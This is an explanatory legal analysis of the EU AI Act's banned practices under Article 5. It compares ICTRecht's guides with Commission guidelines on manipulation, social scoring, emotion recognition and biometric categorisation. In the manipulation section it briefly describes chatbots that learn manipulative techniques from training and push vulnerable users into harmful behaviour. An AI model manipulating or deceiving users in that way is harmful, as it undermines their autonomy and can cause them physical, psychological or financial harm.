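# Arnoud Engelfriet on the AI practices banned by Article 5 of the EU AI Act

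## Who Engelfriet is and how Article 5 works

Arnoud Engelfriet is a Dutch computer scientist and IT lawyer who has worked on the border between computing and law since 1993. He is Chief Knowledge Officer of ICTRecht, a legal consultancy in Amsterdam, and leads its training academy, where he started CAICO, a certified course for AI compliance officers, according to the firm's profile *Arnoud Engelfriet*. He lectures at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and has blogged about IT law and technology every working day since 2007. Earlier, he spent ten years as intellectual property counsel at Philips. His books include *The Annotated AI Act*, an article-by-article analysis; the bookseller Wristers lists a 450-page edition from October 2025.

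The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and its Article 5 lists the uses of AI that it bans. ICTRecht explains the law in three guides: a Dutch factsheet (*De AI Act*), a Dutch cheat sheet (*AI Act*) and an English web page (*Discover everything about the AI Act. Download our Cheat Sheet*). The guides are unsigned and do not quote Engelfriet's book or blog, so their opinions count here as the firm's, not his. The factsheet is the fullest, but it predates the EU's July 2026 amendments to Article 5, which have left one of its claims outdated.

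### What Article 5 bans, and for whom

Article 5 began with eight bans. They cover harmful manipulation and deception, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting from profiling alone whether someone will commit a crime, building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, emotion recognition in workplaces and education, biometric categorisation to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation, and live biometric identification for law enforcement in public places. In 2026 the EU added a ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

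Article 5 applies to "AI systems", which the Act defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. According to ICTRecht, software can fall under the Act if it works out its own decision rules, but not if it only follows if-then rules that a person wrote in advance.

For most of the bans, Article 5 forbids three separate acts: placing a system on the market, putting it into service, and using it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the definitions. Placing on the market means making a system available in the EU for the first time. Putting into service means supplying it for first use, either to the organisation that will run it or for the supplier's own use.

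These acts cover both providers and deployers. The provider is the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells a tool that reads the emotions of call-centre staff, and a call centre runs it, each breaks the ban separately, and the call centre cannot blame its supplier. A company that builds such a tool for its own staff is both provider and deployer. The ban on live identification for law enforcement is narrower because it covers only use, so a supplier may still sell such a system in the EU as a high-risk system.

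Article 5 applies to a provider outside the EU if it sells into the EU or if someone uses the system's output there. The Act's general exemption for open-source software does not cover practices banned by Article 5. The Act does exclude systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes and systems made solely for scientific research. It also places no obligations on private individuals for their non-professional use of AI.

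### Dates, guidelines and fines

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the original eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, with no transition period for systems already in use. The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) two days after the bans took effect. Companies and regulators rely on these guidelines for examples, but they are not binding, as Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) notes in *Prohibited practices*. The agency also stresses that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. A court can interpret a ban differently from the Commission, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say.

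The rules on fines took effect later, on 2 August 2025, according to ICTRecht. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is 35 million euros or, for companies, 7% of worldwide group turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any group with a turnover above 500 million euros. For breaking the rules on high-risk systems (systems that the Act allows under strict requirements), the maximum is 15 million euros or 3%. The maximums are lower for small and medium-sized companies and start-ups.

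In its review of the list of bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission gives a different date for enforcement. It wrote that the enforcement rules for Article 5 would apply only from 2 August 2026 and that member states were still designating their authorities. The dates differ because the Act's chapter on penalties started to apply in August 2025, while the chapter that gives market surveillance authorities their powers started a year later. In between, the Act set fines for violating the bans, but the authorities that were to investigate violations did not yet have those powers. The Netherlands was among the countries running late, and its government had not formally appointed any supervisor when ICTRecht wrote its factsheet. The plan was to let existing regulators cover the sectors they already supervise and to have the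 Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, take the rest.

### The 2026 review and the Digital Omnibus

The Act requires the Commission to check every year whether the list of bans needs changing. The Commission delivered its first review on 20 May 2026 and set two conditions for a new ban. The practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights in a way that Article 5 does not yet cover, and other EU legislation must leave a gap. Even then, the Commission can only propose a change, because amending Article 5 requires new legislation.

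Few of those consulted wanted changes to the list of banned practices. Most member states at the relevant meeting saw no need for any, and nine confirmed this in writing. Slightly more than 10% of the 547 responses to a public consultation proposed additional bans. The Commission also went through 3,791 incidents recorded by the OECD's incident monitor between January 2024 and May 2025. It selected about 30% for closer study, and roughly two thirds of those either fell under Article 5 or came close enough to raise the question of a ban. This evidence is rough because the monitor draws mostly on media reports, many of the incidents happened outside Europe, and the summaries were often too short to classify with confidence.

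The Commission found one gap, concerning sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. It concluded that the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities do not cover the systems that produce this material, because those systems do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. It judged that a substantive evaluation of everything else would have to wait for practical experience. That judgement reflects a lack of evidence and does not show that the other bans work.

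By then the legislators were already closing the gap through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the Council had agreed in a letter of 13 May to accept the text that Parliament adopted on 16 June. That text became the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

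The Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial summary, the delay is 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and 12 months for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force, according to the same summary, so the eight original bans stayed in place.

Sources differ only in whether they count the addition as one ban or two. The European Commission's general page on the law, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices and treats the new one as a single item. The lawyer and newsletter author Luiza Jarovsky, in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), quotes two new points of Article 5(1), point (ba) on intimate images and point (bb) on child sexual abuse material. The start date is undisputed, and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*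 (2026) gives it as 2 December 2026. The guidelines of February 2025 predate the ban and do not cover it. A Swedish news item, Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for it until 8 January 2027.

### Is the AI Act a pyramid?

Most introductions to the AI Act show a pyramid with the banned practices at the top, high-risk systems below them, then systems with transparency duties, and a broad base of everything else. The Commission still uses the picture. In its factsheet, ICTRecht calls it not quite right, because the categories overlap. The duty to be open about the use of AI applies to a system whether or not it is high-risk, and the rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models like the one behind ChatGPT, stand apart from the other categories. (The firm does not hold to this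 everywhere. Its own cheat sheet sets out the usual four levels.)

The objection is sound, as emotion recognition shows. Outside workplaces and education, such a system is high-risk and its deployer must also inform the people exposed to it, so a pyramid would have to place it on two levels. In an office, the same software is generally illegal. Its legal status depends on whether a particular use fits a description in the law, not on how dangerous the technology seems in general. ICTRecht likewise says of high-risk systems that organisations do not have to estimate the level of risk themselves, because the Act contains a fixed series of questions. On the firm's reading, AI for a railway's cybersecurity is not high-risk, although railways are critical infrastructure, because the list mentions only physical protection.

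ICTRecht takes this reasoning one step further, arguing that it makes little sense to test general-purpose AI against the bans because such AI has no specific intended use to test. The Omnibus has weakened that argument, since point (ba) covers any AI system that "generates or manipulates" the forbidden images, with no mention of what the system is for. The provider of a general image generator now has good reason to run the test.

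### Are the bans absolute?

ICTRecht also writes in the factsheet that the bans are absolute, so an organisation cannot justify a banned practice by weighing interests or by getting consent from the people concerned. ICTRecht is warning readers not to assume that Article 5 works like the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Under the GDPR, an organisation can sometimes justify processing personal data by showing that its legitimate interest outweighs the interests of the people involved, and explicit consent can lift the prohibition on leaving decisions about people to a computer.

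The warning is exactly right for some bans. Article 5 makes no exception for a company that builds a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet, however useful the database may be. The Commission describes the bans as aimed at practices that violate fundamental rights by their very nature, which also supports the warning.

But several other bans contain exceptions. An employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. The ban on predicting crime does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. Unlike ICTRecht, Kienhuis Legal, another Dutch law firm, starts from the premise that not all the prohibitions are absolute, so an organisation has to check whether its plan falls within an exception.

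Live identification for law enforcement is the hardest case for ICTRecht's position. Police may use it only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and only where strictly necessary. Article 5(2) also seems to require a weighing of interests, because police must consider how serious the harm would be without the system and how using it would affect the rights and freedoms of everyone concerned.

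The definition of banned social scoring itself requires weighing. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also sets out, the ban applies when a score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour behind it. Deciding whether treatment is disproportionate requires comparing it with the behaviour. The manipulation ban also involves a judgement of degree, because the harm must be "significant".

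ICTRecht's claim that the bans are "absolute" is mostly right if it means that no argument about business interests or social benefit can make a practice lawful once it falls under a ban. Questions of proportion and degree still decide whether it does. In this sense, the claim holds for seven of the original eight bans, with live identification as the exception. But the factsheet does not explain this, and a reader could easily take "absolute" to mean that the bans need no analysis. An employer who did so might switch off a lawful system that warns drivers when they are dozing off.

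ICTRecht's claim that consent does not lift the bans was close to correct when it was written. None of the eight original bans has a general exception for people who agree, so an employee's consent does not make emotion recognition at work legal. The nearest thing to an exception is a recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, which leaves room for lawful medical treatment such as psychotherapy with the patient's explicit consent. Since 2 December 2026, the claim has no longer held for every ban, because the new ban on intimate images applies only where the person has not given "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent", in the wording that Jarovsky quotes. A film studio that generates a nude scene of an adult actor does not break this ban if the actor has validly consented to that specific scene. A lawyer relying on the factsheet alone would conclude that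 the actor's consent made no difference.

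## Manipulation and social scoring: when influence or scoring becomes illegal

In its factsheet, ICTRecht writes that the legislator strictly prohibits systems that manipulate the human psyche or facilitate social control. Most attempts to influence or score people remain legal, however. Advertisers and health apps try to change people's behaviour, and banks score their customers. The bans on manipulation and social scoring each have several conditions, all of which a system must meet to be banned. ICTRecht does not list these conditions, so an organisation has to consult the law and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025.

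### Manipulative techniques

The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) has four conditions. First, someone must place the system on the market, put it into service or use it. Second, the system must deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Third, those techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, meaning that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Fourth, this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person, someone else or a group. The Danish digital agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, in *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker*, splits the third condition into three, which makes it easier to check a real system because a technique can change what people do without impairing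 their judgement.

Critics object that the Act leaves its key terms undefined. The European Commission's guidelines confirm that the Act doesn't define subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and they explain what each term means. Subliminal techniques influence people without their noticing, for example with an image shown too briefly to be consciously perceived. Manipulative techniques are meant to influence or control behaviour in ways that undermine a person's autonomy, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or vulnerabilities. They can be illegal even if people know that a system is trying to influence them, because they may still be unable to resist. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, for example when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to scam someone.

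The Commission argues that the ban covers a system that learns manipulative techniques even if nobody intended it to, although the word "purposefully" suggests that a person must have wanted the manipulation. According to the Commission, a system can learn such techniques from its training data, or because people give it better ratings during training when it uses them. If the manipulation is incidental, the ban does not apply as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions. The Commission is similarly lenient about chatbots that make things up by accident, provided that users know the system's limits, safeguards are in place and nobody intends or deploys the system for sensitive areas such as health or elections.

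This reading is open to challenge. In the Act, "objective, or the effect" describes the distortion of behaviour, while "purposefully" describes the technique. A company could argue that an accidental technique is not purposeful, even if an unintended effect may count as a distortion. The Commission's guidelines would support this argument, since they call for a narrow interpretation of the bans in view of the high fines.

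If the Commission is right, however, ICTRecht's argument against testing general-purpose AI also fails for manipulation, even though such AI has no specific intended use. The guidelines distinguish a system's manipulative objective from its intended purpose, and note that providers rarely mention that objective in their manuals or sales material. A regulator can therefore examine what a general chatbot does to its users without first establishing its purpose.

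ICTRecht's most relevant practical advice is that chatbots must disclose that they are AI and deepfakes must carry a visible label. The Commission agrees that such disclosure reduces the risk of deception, but adds that a labelled deepfake or chatbot can still distort people's behaviour enough to fall under the ban. Following ICTRecht's advice therefore meets a separate transparency duty and lowers an organisation's risk under Article 5(1)(a), but does not rule out a violation.

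### Where lawful persuasion ends

According to the European Commission, material distortion goes beyond lawful persuasion because it substantially reduces a person's ability to make an informed and autonomous decision. To make an informed decision, people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the system may affect their behaviour.

One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot intended to help users live healthily and give them tailored advice on psychological and physical exercises. Trying to change users' behaviour in this way is legal. It becomes illegal if the chatbot exploits the vulnerabilities of certain users and pushes them into dangerous habits, such as excessive sport without rest or water, when the provider could reasonably expect some of them to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack or another serious health problem. The ban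 applies even if the provider intended none of this, provided that the chatbot can distort behaviour in this harmful way and the provider took no appropriate measures to prevent it.

Whether a chatbot is legal depends on more than how persuasive it is. It can lawfully talk thousands of reluctant users into a daily walk, but it may break the law if it persuades even a few vulnerable people to exercise until they collapse.

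For borderline cases, the Commission borrows a test from EU consumer law. Regulators should ask whether the technique is likely to impair the judgement of an average member of the group it targets, but they don't have to prove that it has already done so. Where a system tailors its messages to individuals, they may also look at its effect on a specific person. The consumer cases offer some guidance on what "average" means. The Court of Justice has accepted that the way a seller presents accurate information can mislead people and, in *Compass Banca* (November 2024), that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions.

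The guidelines address the criticism about undefined terms by clarifying the three techniques well, but they are less clear on questions of degree. They explain "appreciable" impairment as a "substantially reduced" ability to decide, which replaces one vague word with another. The consumer cases concern buying decisions, so they help most when a system tries to sell something and much less when a chatbot changes someone's eating habits or political opinions.

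### Significant harm

The book chapter *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) recounts that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the manipulation ban targeted subliminal techniques. In *The proposal for an EU AI Act of 21 April 2021*, the legal scholar Hildebrandt (2021) noted that the proposal required physical or psychological harm. The final text adds manipulative and deceptive techniques and does not limit the type of harm, but the harm must now be "significant".

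The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types of harm. The victim can be someone other than the person the system manipulates. For example, a chatbot that incites its users to attack a minority harms people who may never have used it.

Psychological harm is the hardest to assess because it can build up slowly and is difficult to measure. A companion chatbot might worsen a lonely user's condition over many months without sending any message that looks harmful. The Commission says such gradual harm counts if it is reasonably likely. A regulator would still have to show a plausible causal link between the chatbot's technique, the user's distorted behaviour and the harm, which will be difficult when the user was already unwell.

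The amount of money a victim must lose to meet the threshold for financial harm is also still undecided. The Commission has set no amount and is watching how national authorities apply the threshold to AI-assisted scams. ICTRecht's factsheet contains no rule of thumb either.

### The conditions for social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) bans social scoring by AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics. The ban applies only if the resulting score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment that either occurs in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data originated, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. It does not require significant harm or any manipulation.

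Suppose a landlord's AI system rejects tenants because of how they behaved at school. This is the first kind of treatment, because the data come from an unrelated context. If the system instead rejects people for years because they once paid rent two days late, the data come from a related context, but the treatment is probably disproportionate. Either kind of treatment is enough for the ban to apply if the other conditions are also met.

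The words "over a certain period of time" suggest that a one-off rating is not enough. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der foretager social bedømmelse* (2025), the Danish guide to this ban, treats the period as a separate condition. ICTRecht does not discuss this condition or explain when two contexts are "unrelated", which organisations combining data from several sources most need to know.

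### Does the ban cover only governments?

The factsheet gives "social scoring by governments" as an example of a banned practice. The example is correct but poorly chosen, because it describes the scope of the 2021 proposal, not the final law.

*Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* (Genicot, 2025) traces the ban on social scoring to China's Social Credit System, a government plan announced in 2014 to rate every citizen's good behaviour. The EU's 2021 draft accordingly banned such scoring by public authorities. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, wanted to extend the ban to private and semi-private organisations, so that nobody could use such scores to decide, for instance, who qualifies for a loan or a mortgage.

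The legislators did extend the social scoring ban to private organisations. The final text does not mention public authorities, and the Future of Privacy Forum reads it as covering both public and private organisations. The European Commission evidently agrees, since it warns in its guidelines that traders who use social scoring may also be violating consumer law.

An insurer or housing company that reads only ICTRecht's factsheet could easily conclude that the ban on social scoring does not apply to it, because the factsheet's example refers to scoring "by governments". ICTRecht does not claim that companies are free to do what governments may not. It introduces the example with the Dutch for "among other things", and its cheat sheet lists social scoring as banned without saying by whom. ICTRecht could prevent the misunderstanding by deleting "by governments" from the factsheet.

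### Is risk profiling a form of social scoring?

Extending the ban to companies left open which of their scores it covers. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) had already invited comments on manipulation when it asked the public about social scoring on 18 December 2024, a date recorded in DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. The most far-reaching answer came from Amnesty International Nederland (2024), together with the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and the Dutch lawyers' committee for human rights, NJCM. (Their submission bears the date 2 February 2024, but the year must be a slip for 2025, since it responds to the AP's questions.)

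The three organisations argue that automated risk profiling falls under the ban. In their view, a risk profile is a social score because it measures a person's trustworthiness by estimating how likely they are to break a rule. They apply this argument to work, housing, education, health care, social security and finance, including credit scoring.

Their best example is SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data on debts, electricity and water use, and household composition to find people who might be committing fraud. People don't give a water company their data to help the state investigate benefit claims, so the argument about unrelated contexts is strong here. A court in The Hague ruled SyRI unlawful in February 2020, before the AI Act existed.

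Another of their examples, a risk profile used by the Dutch student finance agency DUO, fits the ban less well. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used the profile to select students for home visits to check whether they really lived away from their parents. The profile included the type of education and the distance to the parents' home, and Amnesty found that it discriminated against students by race and by economic and social situation. But it ran on fixed rules, so under ICTRecht's interpretation of what counts as AI, the Act's ban on social scoring could not apply to it. Amnesty and its partners acknowledge the uncertainty and point out that discriminatory systems are illegal whether or not the AI Act applies.

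Genicot reads the ban more narrowly. Organisations in Europe already score people to assess their creditworthiness, monitor their productivity at work or detect fraud, and in Genicot's view the Act does not intend to ban these practices but treats them as high-risk. ICTRecht's factsheet points the same way, since it lists the assessment of creditworthiness among the high-risk uses. (It also notes that fraud detection is exempt from that particular item, so not every fraud score is high-risk.)

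The list of high-risk uses is the best argument against reading the Act as a blanket ban on risk profiling, since the legislators would probably not have written detailed requirements for credit scoring if they had meant to outlaw all of it. But the list does not protect every credit score. A lender that assesses applicants on their income and repayment history is doing what the list describes. If it rejects applicants because of their friends on social media, it may well be using data from an unrelated context, and the ban can apply.

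The two sides are also closer than they first appear. In their detailed answers to the AP, Amnesty International Nederland and its partners say that profiling is banned when the other conditions of Article 5(1)(c) are met. This is a weaker claim than their general statement that risk profiling falls under the ban. They also admit that they have not researched unfavourable treatment by private companies and only assume that it occurs in credit scoring. Their evidence about the Dutch government is much better, but it supports a ban on systems like SyRI rather than on credit scoring as such.

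In doubtful cases, Amnesty and its partners want a broad interpretation, a strict test of whether a score is proportionate, and a rule that the organisation using the system must prove it is lawful. The Commission favours a narrow interpretation, although it also says that the Act must be read in the light of fundamental rights. The choice matters now because the requirements for high-risk systems, including those that help decide on credit, apply only from 2 December 2027, according to Law & More's *Chatbot rules under the EU AI Act*. Until then, a doubtful credit score is either illegal or free of those requirements, though data protection law applies in both cases.

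CAIDP Europe, a policy group that works on AI and democratic values, told the AP that the line between known, inferred and predicted characteristics is unclear. Amnesty and its partners consider that line unimportant, and the text supports them, because the ban treats all three the same. If software marks a customer as unreliable, the organisation using it needs to know where the data came from and what happens to the customer as a result, but not whether the software inferred or predicted the unreliability.

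According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks feedback on AI social scoring prohibition*, respondents also warned that transparency alone cannot prevent unfair outcomes, and called for independent audits and ways to challenge a score. These demands matter most for scoring that remains legal. The Act partly meets them by giving people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system makes a decision that affects them. ICTRecht points out that this right is separate from whether the system was allowed to make the decision.

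## Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation: what may be inferred from face, voice and body

The ban on social scoring treats known and inferred traits alike. For emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, the law bans the inference itself, so an organisation has to know what its software infers and from which data. The ban on emotion recognition in Article 5(1)(f) covers all emotions, but only at work and in education. Article 5(1)(g) bans biometric categorisation in any setting if it infers one of a short list of traits, such as race or sexual orientation.

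The cheat sheet from Engelfriet's firm, ICTRecht, lists emotion recognition at work as banned but omits the bans on emotion recognition in education and on biometric categorisation. The firm's factsheet gives neither emotion recognition nor biometric categorisation as an example of a banned practice. A school that relied on these guides could easily conclude that it may monitor its pupils' emotions.

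### Why the source of the data matters

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, but it does not mention biometric data. Elsewhere, the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. For consistency, the European Commission reads the two provisions together and concludes that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data.

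Borrowing the definition narrows the ban in one respect but also widens it to cover intentions. The legal scholar Marassi (2025) concludes in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* that the ban extends to software that claims to detect a worker's intentions. The Commission also wants "emotion" read broadly, and a company cannot escape the ban by calling anger an "attitude".

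A court could reject the Commission's narrower reading. The legislators had a defined term available but did not use it in the ban, perhaps because they wanted the ban to be wider. If so, software that guesses employees' moods from their emails would also be illegal. But one reason the Act's preamble gives for the ban is that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, a concern that fits faces and voices better than written text. The Commission's reading is therefore more likely to be right.

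The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the GDPR, it does not require that the data make it possible to identify a person uniquely. Software that analyses the pitch of a voice therefore uses biometric data even if it cannot tell whose voice it is. The same is true of software that analyses facial expressions, posture, gait, heartbeat, brain activity or typing rhythm.

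Software that analyses an office chat may look for emotions in what employees type but not in how they type it. This is odd, since a message complaining about the boss reveals more than a few hesitant keystrokes do. Other rules still apply to such software. ICTRecht lists the assessment of staff among the high-risk uses, and data protection law also covers the messages.

None of the Commission's examples covers software that transcribes speech and analyses only the words. Such software probably falls outside the ban, because it infers emotion from the wording and not from the voice. If it also uses volume or tone, the ban applies.

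### Smiles, fatigue and stress

The preamble excludes expressions and gestures that anyone can see, unless someone uses them to identify or infer emotions. A broadcaster may use software to count how often its newsreaders smile, but not to conclude that they are happy. Marassi worries that providers will exploit this distinction by selling mood detectors as smile detectors. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) raised the same concern with the AP.

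A supermarket that ranks its cashiers by smiles per hour would be a borderline case, because the software only counts smiles and the manager infers who is unhappy. The Commission considers it illegal for a supermarket to track its employees' happiness with cameras, but does not explain whether the software itself must infer the emotion for the ban to apply.

Physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions either, so a system that warns a lorry driver who is nodding off does not need an exception. Marassi describes a headband, from a case study by the EU's workplace safety agency, that reads workers' brain waves to detect fatigue and brief lapses into sleep. The headband uses biometric data, but it falls outside the ban if it measures only fatigue. If it also reported boredom, the ban would apply unless the employer had a medical or safety reason.

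Stress is harder to classify. The AP asked the public about emotion recognition on 31 October 2024 and published a summary of the responses on 20 February 2025, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Responses and next steps call ban emotion recognition in workplace* (2025). Respondents said that stress, pain and fatigue can each be both an emotion and a physical state. The preamble settles this for pain and fatigue but does not mention stress. The Commission does not classify stress directly, but says that employers may not justify general stress monitoring on health or safety grounds. Marassi infers that the Commission regards stress as an emotion. This must be right, because otherwise such monitoring would not need a justification under Article 5. An employer considering stress-measuring wristbands for staff should assume that the ban applies.

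Respondents also found the difference between emotions and intentions unclear. The Commission has not defined it, but it matters little in practice if the ban covers both. ICTRecht's guides do not discuss stress, intentions or the difference between a smile and happiness.

### Recruitment and education

The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include shops, cars, building sites and video calls. In its view, the ban protects contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. The digital rights group CDT (2025) emphasises that job applicants are also covered, although they have no contract. The Commission reasons that the imbalance of power already exists when someone applies for a job.

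A recruiter therefore may not use software that assesses from a video interview how enthusiastic a candidate is. Software that ranks application letters by the relevance of the CV does not break the ban on emotion recognition, because it analyses text and infers no emotions. However, ICTRecht uses it as an example of a system that cannot be exempted from the high-risk rules on the ground that it does only preparatory work.

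In education, the ban covers public and private institutions at every level, including their admission tests. Whether it applies depends largely on who requires the software. Someone may choose to learn Spanish at home with an app that detects frustration, but a school may not make its pupils use the same app. A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to see whether they are looking at forbidden notes. The system becomes illegal if it also detects anxiety.

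### A call centre that analyses both voices

An insurer's call-centre software might flag when a customer or an employee sounds angry. Article 5(1)(f) bans using it on employees but not on customers, even though the software infers the same emotion from the same kind of data, perhaps with the same model. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, gives tracking call-centre employees' anger as an example of a banned practice. The Commission mentions that analysing customers' voices can help employees cope with angry callers.

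The two uses differ because employees depend on their employer. An employee who objects to the software may fear for their job, while a customer can usually hang up and find another insurer. This argument is weaker for someone calling a benefits office, who cannot go elsewhere, but the ban does not protect that caller either. Amnesty International (2025) and other civil society groups told the AP that emotion recognition should be illegal outside work and education too.

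The insurer must still follow several rules when it analyses customers' voices. The system is high-risk, so the postponed requirements will apply to it from December 2027. The Act's transparency rules have required the insurer to tell callers about the analysis since 2 August 2026, as Fisher (2026) points out in *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?*. ICTRecht's cheat sheet correctly advises organisations to inform people about emotion recognition where it is allowed. Data protection law also applies, and if the insurer used a caller's distress to push them into a harmful decision, it could violate the bans on manipulation or on exploiting vulnerabilities.

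Emotion recognition may not work even where it is legal. The AP warns that it rests on disputed assumptions about what emotions are and whether they can be measured, according to Security Management's *AP waarschuwt voor inzetten AI bij herkennen van emoties*.

The insurer must also keep its employees' voices out of the analysis, which is easiest if the telephone system records each speaker on a separate channel. The Commission accepts that some systems, such as voice monitors for emergency calls, cannot avoid capturing employees. It considers them lawful if assessing employees is not their main aim, and holds the deployer responsible for ensuring that employees do not suffer as a result. An ordinary call centre that could easily separate the two voices would have trouble relying on this.

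If the insurer ranks its employees by how angry their customers sound, the software infers only the customers' emotions, so the ban on emotion recognition probably does not apply. But the ranking monitors employees' performance, which is itself a high-risk use.

Fisher warns that the ban could affect quality-control tools that score an employee's tone, analytics that flag stress and coaching systems that claim to recognise emotional delivery. An insurer may have bought such a feature as part of a larger package without noticing it, but regulators can also act against organisations that use prohibited AI unknowingly, according to the law firm Holla's *The AI Act explained* (2025).

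The Commission would allow some emotion recognition for training, although Article 5(1)(f) makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. It would let a call centre analyse employees' emotions for their personal training, provided that the results do not reach HR and cannot affect assessments, promotions or the working relationship in any other way. It would also let a drama school use emotion recognition in role-play if the results do not count towards a student's marks. This fits the purpose of the ban, because a private training tool gives an employer little extra power. But a call centre that relies on this allowance risks a court disagreeing with the Commission. It is safer here to follow ICTRecht's warning that the bans are absolute, although that warning is too blunt elsewhere.

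### Medical and safety reasons

The Commission reads the two written exceptions narrowly. For therapy, it accepts only medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements, though it also accepts tools that help employees or students with autism or make work or education more accessible to blind or deaf people. It rejects systems that measure general well-being, motivation or job satisfaction.

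More surprisingly, the Commission also rejects systems that detect burnout or depression at work or in education. Depression is a medical condition, so the words "medical reasons" could easily cover detecting it. The Commission seems to fear that almost any monitoring of staff could pass as health care. Marassi shares this concern and notes that office wellness programmes are often closely tied to productivity tracking. The Commission's position makes sense for an employer who screens the whole workforce, but is harder to defend for a company doctor who examines one employee at their request.

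The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer may measure stress or lack of concentration in someone who works with dangerous machinery or chemicals, but may not use the results to assess that person's work. It would be illegal to take the same measurements of an office worker. Marassi likewise thinks the exception could cover stress and attention monitoring in construction and transport.

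Even then, the employer must show an objective need and check whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same result. The Commission wants limits on how long the monitoring lasts and how many people it affects, and it suggests obtaining a written expert opinion beforehand. National law can be stricter and could, for example, forbid employers to use emotion recognition even for medical purposes.

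Marassi would apply this proportionality test to fatigue detection too. Under the Commission's reading, however, a system that measures only fatigue falls outside the ban, so it does not need the exception. Its use at work must still comply with data protection and workplace safety law.

### Biometric categorisation

If the insurer's software used callers' voices to sort them by race, it would be illegal even though they are customers. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to sort individual people by race, religion or philosophical belief, political opinion, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Age and gender are not on the list, so a billboard that chooses its adverts by estimating the age of passers-by does not break this ban.

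A system can break the ban even if its inferences are wrong. The Commission's examples of banned systems include a social media platform that assigns users an assumed political orientation by analysing their photos, then sends them matching political messages.

The ban also depends on the source of the data. The Commission excludes categorisation by social media activity and by clothing or accessories, such as a headscarf or a cross. A system may therefore not guess someone's religion from the shape of their face, but this ban does not stop it from using a cross around their neck, which is much better evidence. Data protection law may still forbid that use.

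The Act's definition of biometric categorisation leaves out features that are both ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. An online shop may therefore analyse a customer's face to show how a pair of glasses would look on it. The political platform cannot use this exclusion. Its sorting of users may be ancillary to its advertising, but no technical reason makes it necessary. (The shop would be safe in any case, because it does not infer any of the listed traits.)

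The ban also does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. For instance, a developer could label the photos in such a dataset by race to test whether a facial recognition system makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. Like the platform, the developer may infer race from a face, but it would do so to check a system rather than to target a person.

The exemption in Article 5(1)(g) is less clear for the police. It covers labelling or filtering "lawfully acquired biometric datasets", or categorising biometric data in law enforcement. A police force could argue that the requirement of lawful acquisition applies only to the first part. The Commission applies it to both, which is the more sensible reading, since otherwise the police could sort people by religion using photos they had no right to hold.

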